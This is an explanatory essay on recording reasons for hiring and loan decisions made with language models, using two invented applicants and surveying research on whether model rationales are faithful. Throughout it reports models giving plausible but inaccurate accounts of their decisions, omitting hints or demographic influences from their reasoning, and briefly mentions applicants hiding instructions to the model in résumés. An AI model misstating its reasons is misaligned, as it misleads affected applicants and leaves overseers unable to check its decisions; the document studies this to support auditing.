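# Documenting Reasons for LLM-Assisted Decisions When the Model's Rationale May Be Unfaithful

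## How a decision made with a language model comes to have a recorded reason

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes more text. Résumés and loan applications are text or can easily be turned into it, so employers and lenders have started to give them to these models and ask for a recommendation. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes how recruiting software now uses language models to extract skills and job histories from résumés and to assess candidates against a recruiter's list of qualifications. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders' adoption of AI of any kind rose to 38% in 2024, and that 63% of the adopters relied on products from outside firms. An organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people is called a *deployer*, as distinct from the company that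 built the system.

People who are turned down for a job or a loan often want to know why, and in many places the law requires the deployer to tell them something or to keep records. A language model makes this look easy because it will write reasons for anything it recommends. A *rationale* is text in which a language model states reasons for its output, whether written before, with or after the answer. Researchers have tested rationales and found problems with many of them. So it matters how a rationale gets from the model into a letter or a file, and what else along the way could be mistaken for the reason for the decision.

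### Two applicants

Two invented cases can show this. Because they are invented, their facts can include what actually caused the model's output, which a real deployer has to work to find out.

Joan Petrie applies to be a payroll clerk at Carrow Freight, a haulage company that hires in New York City, Denver, Los Angeles and Rotterdam. The posting requires three years of payroll work and recent experience with PayLine, a payroll program. Joan has nine years of payroll work, but she last used PayLine four years ago. Her résumé also shows a fourteen-month gap, when she was caring for her father. Carrow's screening model gives her 58 points out of 100, and she needed 70 for an interview. She would have scored 63 with recent PayLine experience, or 74 without the gap.

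Victor Amaya asks Lakemont Home Loans for $310,000 to buy a house. Lakemont lends in several US states and has a sister company in Ireland. Amaya's case takes its set-up from the prompt Agarwal and colleagues wrote for their audit of mortgage decisions. That prompt gives the model the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments), the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), and the loan's purpose and type. It also gives the neighbourhood's income relative to the wider metropolitan area and the percentage of its residents who belong to minorities. It then lists nine numbered grounds for denial and specifies a two-line reply, with the decision on the first line and the numbers of the grounds on the second.

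Lakemont's model denies Victor's loan and gives reasons number 1, debt-to-income ratio, and number 3, credit history. A loan officer signs off on the refusal. Victor's ratio is 44%, and Lakemont's written policy sets a ceiling of 43%. But the ratio did not affect the model's decision, because the model would also have refused him at 38%. The decision depended on his neighbourhood, since the model approves the loan at the same 44% ratio when given the figures for another part of the city.

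### From the file to the record

Joan's application goes through roughly the stages that Roy and colleagues describe for a résumé screener: intake, controls on who may instruct the model, evaluation, an assessment record, and human review. Nearly every stage produces text that someone could later cite as the reason for the decision.

| Step | Text that could pass for the reason | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
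| File | The dates on the résumé | Joan |
| Prompt | "Recent PayLine experience required. Advance at 70 or above." | Carrow's personnel staff |
| Model output | "58" | The model |
| Rationale | "Lacks recent hands-on experience with PayLine, which the role requires." | The model |
| Human decision | "Agree, PayLine too long ago." | A recruiter |
| Notice | "Other candidates more closely matched our needs." | Personnel staff, as a template for all rejections |
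| Stored record | "Not qualified: skills" | The software vendor, as a menu item that the recruiter picked |

A résumé contains evidence of qualifications, but it also contains a name and other cues to identity, and some applicants hide instructions to the model in it. The prompt contains the job requirements and the rules for turning an assessment into an interview or a rejection, so Carrow's staff wrote part of Joan's "reason" before she applied.

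The form of the output also affects what a recruiter can check. Roy and colleagues list several forms: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist that marks the evidence for each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and comparisons or rankings of candidates. A recruiter can check each finding in a checklist against the résumé, but with a single score, the rationale is the only account of how the model arrived at it.

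The last row of the table is one item in the *decision record*, which is everything a deployer keeps about one decision (inputs, model output, human notes and notices sent). Roy and colleagues want the record to separate assessments of the evidence from authorised exceptions. If a manager waives the PayLine requirement for Joan, the file should not suggest that she has the required experience.

Victor's file would look much the same, except that his letter would be an *adverse action notice*, which US law requires when a lender refuses credit. In both cases the wording changes at each step, and each author works mostly from what the previous one wrote. Joan lost the interview because of the fourteen-month gap in her résumé, but nothing written afterwards mentions it.

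### Why the answer and the rationale can come apart

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a very large calculation over all the text so far to get a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Joan's 58 takes one or two such rounds. The sentence about PayLine takes perhaps fifteen later rounds, whose input includes the résumé, the prompt and the 58. These later rounds don't have to retrace the calculation that produced the score. They produce words that are likely to follow a low score for a payroll clerk, and a remark about missing software experience is very likely.

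It matters whether a model writes its answer or its rationale first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sets out the difference in symbols, where x is the file, y is the answer and z is the rationale. If the answer comes first, the model draws y from p(y | x), the probabilities of the possible answers given the file, and then draws z from p(z | x, y). Because the rationale is written second, it depends on the answer and cannot influence it. Victor's two-line reply follows this order.

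Lakemont could reverse the order and have the model draw z from p(z | x), then y from p(y | x, z), so that the written reasons could shape the decision. But y would still depend on x as well as z, so the neighbourhood figures could push the answer towards refusal directly rather than through the written reasons. Sun also describes systems that learn to produce the answer and rationale together, as a single draw from p(z, y | x), which can make the two agree better.

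Many models now write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step text that precedes the answer. The vendor may show the deployer only a summary of it, so the deployer's file may not contain the original text.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of an answer and an explanation with different origins. Researchers examined the calculations inside one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. Something similar may well hold for hiring. Recruiters have written many rejection notes, and a model that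 has learned from them can write a good one regardless of how it produces a score.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give two more general causes. A language model carries out many calculations in parallel, and a single line of prose can follow at most one. The model can also often reach the same answer by several routes, so deleting a written step changes nothing. They offer these as plausible hypotheses that rest mainly on work with smaller models. They also report an opposing view that on hard problems the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so the text is part of the calculation.

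Both pictures can be right, for different tasks. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict small models' final answers from their internal state just before they began to write their reasoning. The predictions were reliable on most tasks but much worse on logical deduction, apparently because there the models worked out the answer as they wrote. Scoring a résumé seems closer to the tasks where prediction worked. A model can score Joan's résumé without writing any reasoning, so the reassuring argument about hard problems probably does not apply to her score.

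### What can be wrong with a rationale

A rationale is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it cites exactly the factors that influenced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should distinguish the two, since a rationale can have either property without the other. The PayLine sentence is plausible because the recruiter sees the date on the résumé and agrees. A faithful sentence would be harder for Carrow's lawyers to defend, since it would have read "PayLine experience is four years old, and a fourteen-month employment gap lowered the score further."

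Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. They point out that careful reading cannot help, because people who could tell from the text whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the text.

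Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. It does not need to include every internal calculation.

A rationale can fall short of this by being incomplete or unsound, as defined in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026). It is complete if it cites every factor in the file that had a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every factor it cites had such an effect.

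Joan's rationale is sound but incomplete. She lost five points over her PayLine experience, but she lost more over the gap, which the rationale omits. If she believes the recruiter, takes a PayLine course and reapplies, she will score 63 and Carrow will reject her again.

Victor's rationale is *unsound* because it cites a debt ratio that made no difference and a credit history that the prompt didn't mention. It is also incomplete, since it omits the neighbourhood. Anyone who reads the prompt can catch the error about credit history. The error about the ratio is harder to catch because the 44% figure is correct and above the ceiling, so finding it requires rerunning the application with a different ratio. Barez and colleagues use "sound" in another sense, for reasoning that follows correct standards, such as logic or legal rules. Victor's rationale could pass that test on the ratio and still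 misstate the ratio's part in the decision.

A *post hoc* reason is one that a person or model produced after the decision was reached. Victor's two numbers are post hoc because they come after the word "deny", and the recruiter's note on Joan is post hoc with respect to the score. Cox and colleagues use the term for a chain of thought that a model writes when its answer is already settled. A post hoc reason may still be correct. If Lakemont's model had refused Victor only because of his debt ratio and then written "1", that reason would have been both post hoc and faithful.

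Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model will ever exist, and they would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that credible measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. It argues that requiring an explanation to represent the model's behaviour accurately leaves choices open, such as which changed versions of the input to compare, and that the setting should determine them. For a credit notice, those choices would depend on the form of the notice, the rules on its content and the purposes of disclosure.

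### Three questions in one word

"For what reason did Lakemont refuse Victor?" is at least three questions.

It may be a question about what caused the output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) divides this into three more precise questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. In Victor's case, the answer to all three is the neighbourhood.

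The question may instead be what would justify the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes explaining a decision, which means identifying the factors that led to it, from justifying it, which also means showing why it is right. Lakemont can justify its decision because 44% is above its ceiling of 43%. But a good reason for a decision may not be the reason it was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which may be a good reason for it, but that was not her reason. Lakemont's model perhaps has no motives, but the same distinction applies between a good reason for the decision and the factors that led to it.

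What Lakemont must state depends on which law applies. Suppose the law that applies to Victor requires Lakemont to state only what part the AI system played. Lakemont would then state that a language model read the application and recommended refusal, and that a loan officer made the decision. This is true, as are the answers about the neighbourhood and the ceiling, but it doesn't mention either of them.

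Some writers think that the question of what caused a decision gets too much attention. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that people turned down by a credit system need a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Judges are not asked to explain the brain activity behind their decisions, but a judge who relies on an expert must give more justification than the fact that the expert reached a conclusion. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard.

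Barez and colleagues reject the comparison with people. They argue that in critical matters, others can check a person's stated reasons against documents and other direct evidence, whereas people often use a model's chain of thought without such a check. Training can also teach a model, by design or by accident, to keep an objective out of its text.

Górski is surely right that Victor can do little with a table of numerical weights. But from a justification alone, he would learn about the 43% ceiling and never about the neighbourhood. The comparison with a judge also fails in one practical respect: Lakemont can resubmit Victor's application to the model with one fact changed and no memory of the first run, which nobody can do with a judge.

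## Tests of whether a model's stated reason is the real one

Researchers cannot look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so they test the model's rationale by checking for consequences that would follow if it were faithful. For example, if a clue in the prompt changed the answer, a complete rationale would mention the clue. Each kind of test checks a different consequence, so a rationale can pass one and fail another.

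### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was among the first papers to document unfaithful rationales. It used sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a supposed expert's opinion about the answer. These features changed the models' answers without being mentioned in the written reasoning. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this could not happen if the answer depended only on the written reasoning.

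Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints planted in exam questions, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young then ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

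1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. If it switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A second language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers that acknowledge the hint. Over 10,276 influenced answers it was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own earlier choice.

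These percentages depend heavily on the judge. When Young replaced the single judge with a keyword search backed by a panel of three models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A figure from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judging rule.

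Young also searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user sees. These keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search cannot distinguish a passing mention of the hint from real reliance on it, but the gap is large, and a deployer often has only the final answer on file.

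Chance can also distort the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 answer 198 science questions twice without a hint (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint at the right answer, a tester would have attributed those 16 changes to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) guards against this by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly on its own, and planting hints at wrong answers.

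Models from 2026 still fail hint tests. Luo and colleagues measured chance-corrected acknowledgment rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. When they added an instruction to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, the rates fell to 1.9% for Qwen and zero for Gemma in cases where the hint still changed the answer. Similarly, if Carrow added "disregard employment gaps" to its prompt, any influence the gaps still had might be even harder to find in the rationales.

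Both of those models are small. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests are becoming less informative about the strongest models, because hints change those models' answers less often. They quote Anthropic's statement in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness.

Researchers also dispute what a failure means. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, say that any short account of a very large calculation must leave things out, so a missing hint may show only that the rationale is incomplete, not that it misrepresents the model. They tested this by sampling many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for two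 others. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

That is a fair point about what a model can report, but it is less help to someone who has lost a job or a loan. Joan receives one account of her rejection, not 16, and if that account omits the gap, it is inadequate for her, whatever caused the omission.

A hint test covers only the planted factor and cannot show whether the other factors in the rationale affected the decision. A model that reliably mentions a professor's opinion when it influences the answer may still leave out the influence of a postcode.

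### Editing the chain of thought

If a model relies on its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using an early 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from what remained, and counted how often it gave the same answer as with the full text.

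*LIFT* (2025) gives a version of the measure for a single step. With question q, answer a, and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score for step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with its full reasoning and 0.30 when the reasoning stops after the first sentence. The score for the second sentence is log(0.90/0.30), or about 1.10, so the answer depended on the reasoning from that sentence on. If the probability after one sentence is already 0.88, the score is about 0.02, so the rest of the reasoning hardly affected the answer.

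Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% partway through, the model continued from the false figure, calculated 6%, and chose a wrong option.

The results varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model's answer was usually determined before it wrote anything. Larger models relied less on the chain of thought for most tasks, probably because they could do more of the tasks without it.

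An editing test shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the text accurately describes the answer's causes. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be post hoc and still faithful, or influence the answer and still be unfaithful. If Joan's gap led the model to write "her experience is less current", and those words then lowered her score, the sentence would pass an editing test without telling readers about the gap.

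Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. So a chain of thought that never names a hint can still carry part of the hint's influence on the answer. Their main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Deployers often can't run an editing test, because it requires the full chain of thought, which the vendor may withhold, and a way to feed an altered version back to the model. The test also can't show whether Victor's rationale is the real reason, because the model wrote that rationale after its decision.

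### Comparing a factor's effect with how often the model cites it

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures omissions and false citations together. The researchers use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and to write versions of the question that each change one concept. They run every version many times and calculate two numbers for each concept.

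The *causal effect* (CE) is how far the answers shift when the concept changes. If x is the original question and x′ is a version with a different value for concept C, then

CE(x, C) = average over all x′ of Σ P(y | x′) · ln[ P(y | x′) / P(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the share of explanations, over the original and changed versions, that cite the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It runs from 1, when the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, to −1, when they do the reverse.

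One of their examples is a choice between two applicants for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 chose candidate A, a man, in 26% of 100 trials, and candidate B, a woman, in 74%. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it chose A in 70% and B in 30%. The causal effect of gender is therefore

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42

No explanation in either set of trials cited gender, so its explanation-implied effect is zero.

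For the correlation, take another of their questions. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which of them is "generally incompetent", or that it cannot tell. For GPT-4o, Matton and colleagues report these values:

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
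|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The causal effects average 0.233, so their deviations are −0.203, −0.203 and 0.407. The explanation values average 0.333, so their deviations are 0.667, −0.333 and −0.333. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the results gives −0.203. The correlation is this sum divided by the product of the square roots of the two sums of squared deviations, or −0.203 / (0.498 × 0.816) = −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they use a statistical model that pools information from other questions instead of relying on three points.

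GPT-4o usually answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often picked the man who asked for help. The mention of social status had apparently triggered a safety behavior that the explanations left out, so a hidden influence isn't always a prejudice.

On 30 questions designed to provoke social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and GPT-4o's 0.56 could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86. A model can also score well despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because its explanations cited the men's actions, which did influence its answers, but only 2% of them mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

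Luo and colleagues applied a simplified version to newer models in 2026. On social bias questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.62. On exam questions chosen because a hint had changed the model's answer, they scored 0.27 and 0.34. A model's faithfulness evidently varies with the type of question, so a vendor could not report it as a single score.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to answering what an applicant wants to know, but it assumes that one fact can change while the others stay fixed. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. For example, removing Joan's employment gap requires extending an old job or inventing a new one, and either edit also gives her more experience.

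### Asking what would change the answer

Another test is to have the model name a change to the input that would reverse its decision, then check whether it does. This matters for *recourse*, meaning what a person can change to get a different decision. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that the changes models proposed often did not lead them to the answers they had said would follow.

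Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how far off such proposals are. They used tasks with two to four features, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They ran each model on every combination of values, which showed them every point where its answer changes. Then they had the model propose a change and checked the proposal in a fresh conversation.

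A proposed change to the input is *valid* if it flips the model's answer, and *minimal* if no smaller change would. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk, and would switch to low risk at 125. A proposed change to 110 is valid but not minimal, because it overshoots by 15. A proposed change to 132 is invalid, because the model would still rate the patient as high risk.

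The seven models made both errors. When the prompt asked only for a change that would flip the answer, nearly all proposals were valid, but few were informative. To get a house valued at over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with every feature at its maximum, 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, only 14.9% of these proposals exactly matched a smallest change.

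A model might still name the right factor and misjudge only the threshold, so these failures do not prove that its other explanations are wrong. But they are a good reason to test a model's advice on recourse before putting it in a letter.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a less demanding question: does an explanation help someone else predict what the model will do with a similar case? A second model sees the original case, the answer and a slightly different case, and predicts the new answer with and without the explanation. The score is

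gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Some resembled personnel and credit files, with tasks such as predicting which employees would leave or who had a high income. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. For example, a rise from 80% to 85% is a gain of 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

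This is evidence that explanations from recent models contain information about how they decide, but much of that information may be available to any competent outsider. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (a line of related models) that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed smaller drops.

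Between 5% and 15% of explanations were also so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women and said it was following a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

### How informative the reasoning text is

The strongest defence of reasoning text comes from METR, which treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than an account of the model's thinking. If a model needs the scratchpad for a task, traces of the work should appear there. METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also checked which clues each model could decipher without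 writing anything down.

When a clue required written reasoning, the models almost always showed their work or said that they were using the clue. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 runs. A separate model that saw only the problem and the solver's text detected clue use in 99.3% of the cases where it occurred and raised false alarms in about 4% of cases without a clue. METR's prompts pushed the models hard to use the clues, which may have made them mention clues more often, but exceptions were too rare for the prompts to explain the whole result.

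Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. METR accepts that models often leave out simple clues, and its claim is about behaviour too complex for a model to manage without writing out its reasoning. METR makes an exception for taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a résumé, which is simple enough that the chain of thought may show no sign of it.

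*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is encouraging in a different way. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with a type of choice to make and random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat and might care a lot about ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. In a separate conversation, they then had each model report how heavily it weighed each attribute.

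The weights the models reported correlated with the weights their choices revealed at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The models could not have relied on common sense to report these weights, because the weights were random and the original, untrained models could not guess them. Training the models on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 on choices where it used its own preferences.

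Models can learn to report something true about how they decide, and vendors could train them to do it better. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained. The reports also describe a general policy over many choices between pairs of options, with the same five attributes each time, so they don't show which line of a particular résumé kept someone from getting an interview.

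### Why a résumé or loan file is a harder case

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from tasks where the model has to work something out, whereas a screening model can score a résumé without written reasoning, much as METR's models could use a simple clue. METR's detector could also look for missing steps when a model reached the answer to a hard problem without solving it. A résumé rating has no correct derivation to check against, so a recruiter who reads "Lacks recent PayLine experience" can't tell from those words whether the lack of experience affected the rating.

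The discouraging evidence doesn't fully apply to hiring and lending either. A planted hint doesn't belong in an exam question, while an employment gap is a normal part of a résumé and may be one of a dozen facts that each change the score a little. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without hints, though at fairly low rates. The prediction tests by Mayne, Kang and colleagues are probably the most similar to a loan file, since they use short descriptions of people and a yes-or-no answer. In their income task, explanations were more often misleading when the new case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. If lending is similar, a lender should expect explanations to contain errors about lawful factors as well as conceal bias. Tests on actual hiring and lending prompts give more direct evidence.

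### Why a good average does not certify one rationale

Even if Carrow's vendor shows that its model does well on all these tests, Joan's rationale could still be unfaithful. If GPT-5.2's 7.7% rate of highly misleading explanations also held at Carrow, about 77 of every 1,000 rejections would come with such an explanation, and readers couldn't tell which ones from the text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

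The failures are also unlikely to fall evenly on applicants. A model may give accurate explanations when experience decides the outcome and poor ones when an employment gap does. If few applicants have gaps, its average accuracy on explanations will still be high, even though everyone with a gap may get a wrong one.

Running the same file several times is only a partial test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that identical inputs can produce different answers and explanations, so a single run is weak evidence either way. Repetition would expose a rationale that changes from run to run, but not one that always omits the same factor. GPT-3.5 left gender out of its explanation every time it compared the two nurses, and only swapping their genders revealed its effect.

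## What tests on hiring and lending decisions have found

Researchers have made changes like the nurses' gender swap to thousands of résumés and loan applications. They have studied the models' decisions much more than the reasons the models gave, especially in credit, but several experiments cover both.

### Influences that the rationale leaves out

Earlier studies suggested that a model stops treating candidates differently by race or gender once the prompt tells it not to. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still holds when the prompt looks more like an employer's. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompt contained little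 else, the warnings kept interview rates nearly equal across the groups.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. This happened with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. The gaps were hard to predict. With Meta's company text and a plain yes or no answer, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

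Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, but the name's influence was never mentioned in the reasoning.

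Deleting names would not solve the problem, because gaps reappeared when the researchers signalled race only through an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly white university. The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by neutralising the parts of the model's internal state that track race and gender. But that method requires access to the model's weights, which deployers renting a commercial model do not have.

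Karvonen and Marks knew which influences to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 sample files and proposes facts that might affect the decision.
2. For each fact, it writes two versions of many files, one that emphasises the fact and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
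4. A statistical test compares how many decisions flip in each direction. If the fact had no influence, the two numbers should be about equal.
5. Another model reads the reasoning for the flipped decisions. The fact counts as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it as a ground in no more than 30% of them.

They ran this on seven models, with 1,336 résumés and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. These are some of the influences that the reasoning mostly left out:

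| Decision | Model | What helped the applicant | Rise in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Being female | 5.1 points |
| Interview | QwQ-32B | Speaking Spanish, which the job did not require | 4.0 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Good English | 4.8 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | A formal writing style | 4.4 points |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 6.0 points |
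| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Belonging to a minority religion | 3.7 points |

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who saw only one of the responses would find a true figure and a sensible argument. Across all the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion, the reasoning cited religion 12.4% of the time.

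The individual effects are uncertain, and for about a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Some of the influences may also be legitimate. But the method probably misses some undisclosed influences, because it counts a fact as mentioned even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often described demographic details in loan files as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which passes the test even if those details affected the decision.

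### Removing the facts that the rationale does not credit

If a rationale omits an influence, a deployer could try to obtain a better rationale, or it could remove the influence. Luo and colleagues take the second approach. Applied to the nursing question, their method works like this:

1. The model chooses a nurse and explains its choice.
2. A second model lists the facts in the question and marks those that the explanation credits. Suppose it credits age and skills but not gender.
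3. The second model rewrites the question without the uncredited facts, so neither candidate has a stated gender.
4. The first model answers the new question in a fresh conversation, and the deployer uses only this second answer and explanation.

Gender can no longer affect the choice because the model does not see it. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and nobody has to guess the hidden influence in advance.

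On exam questions with planted hints, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's faithfulness score from 0.27 to 0.87 and Gemma-4-12B's from 0.34 to 0.92. The results were weaker on questions about social bias, which are closer to hiring decisions. Gemma-4-12B's score rose from 0.62 to 0.82, with wide margins of error, but Qwen3.5-9B's stayed at about 0.78. Qwen3.5-9B cited different facts each time it answered, so its second explanation could omit something the first had included.

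The method does nothing about unsound rationales. If a model attributes its decision to a debt ratio that had no effect, the ratio stays in the file and may well appear in the second explanation too.

The method may also be hard to apply to Joan's résumé. It deletes everything the rationale does not cite, and her one-sentence rationale about PayLine cites neither her employment gap nor her nine years of payroll work. Deleting only the gap would raise her score to 74 and get her an interview, but the method would delete the payroll work too. Carrow would first need a rationale that covered her strengths as well as her weaknesses. Luo and colleagues tested short questions rather than whole résumés, so they did not face this problem on the same scale.

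### Mortgage decisions and the reasons for them

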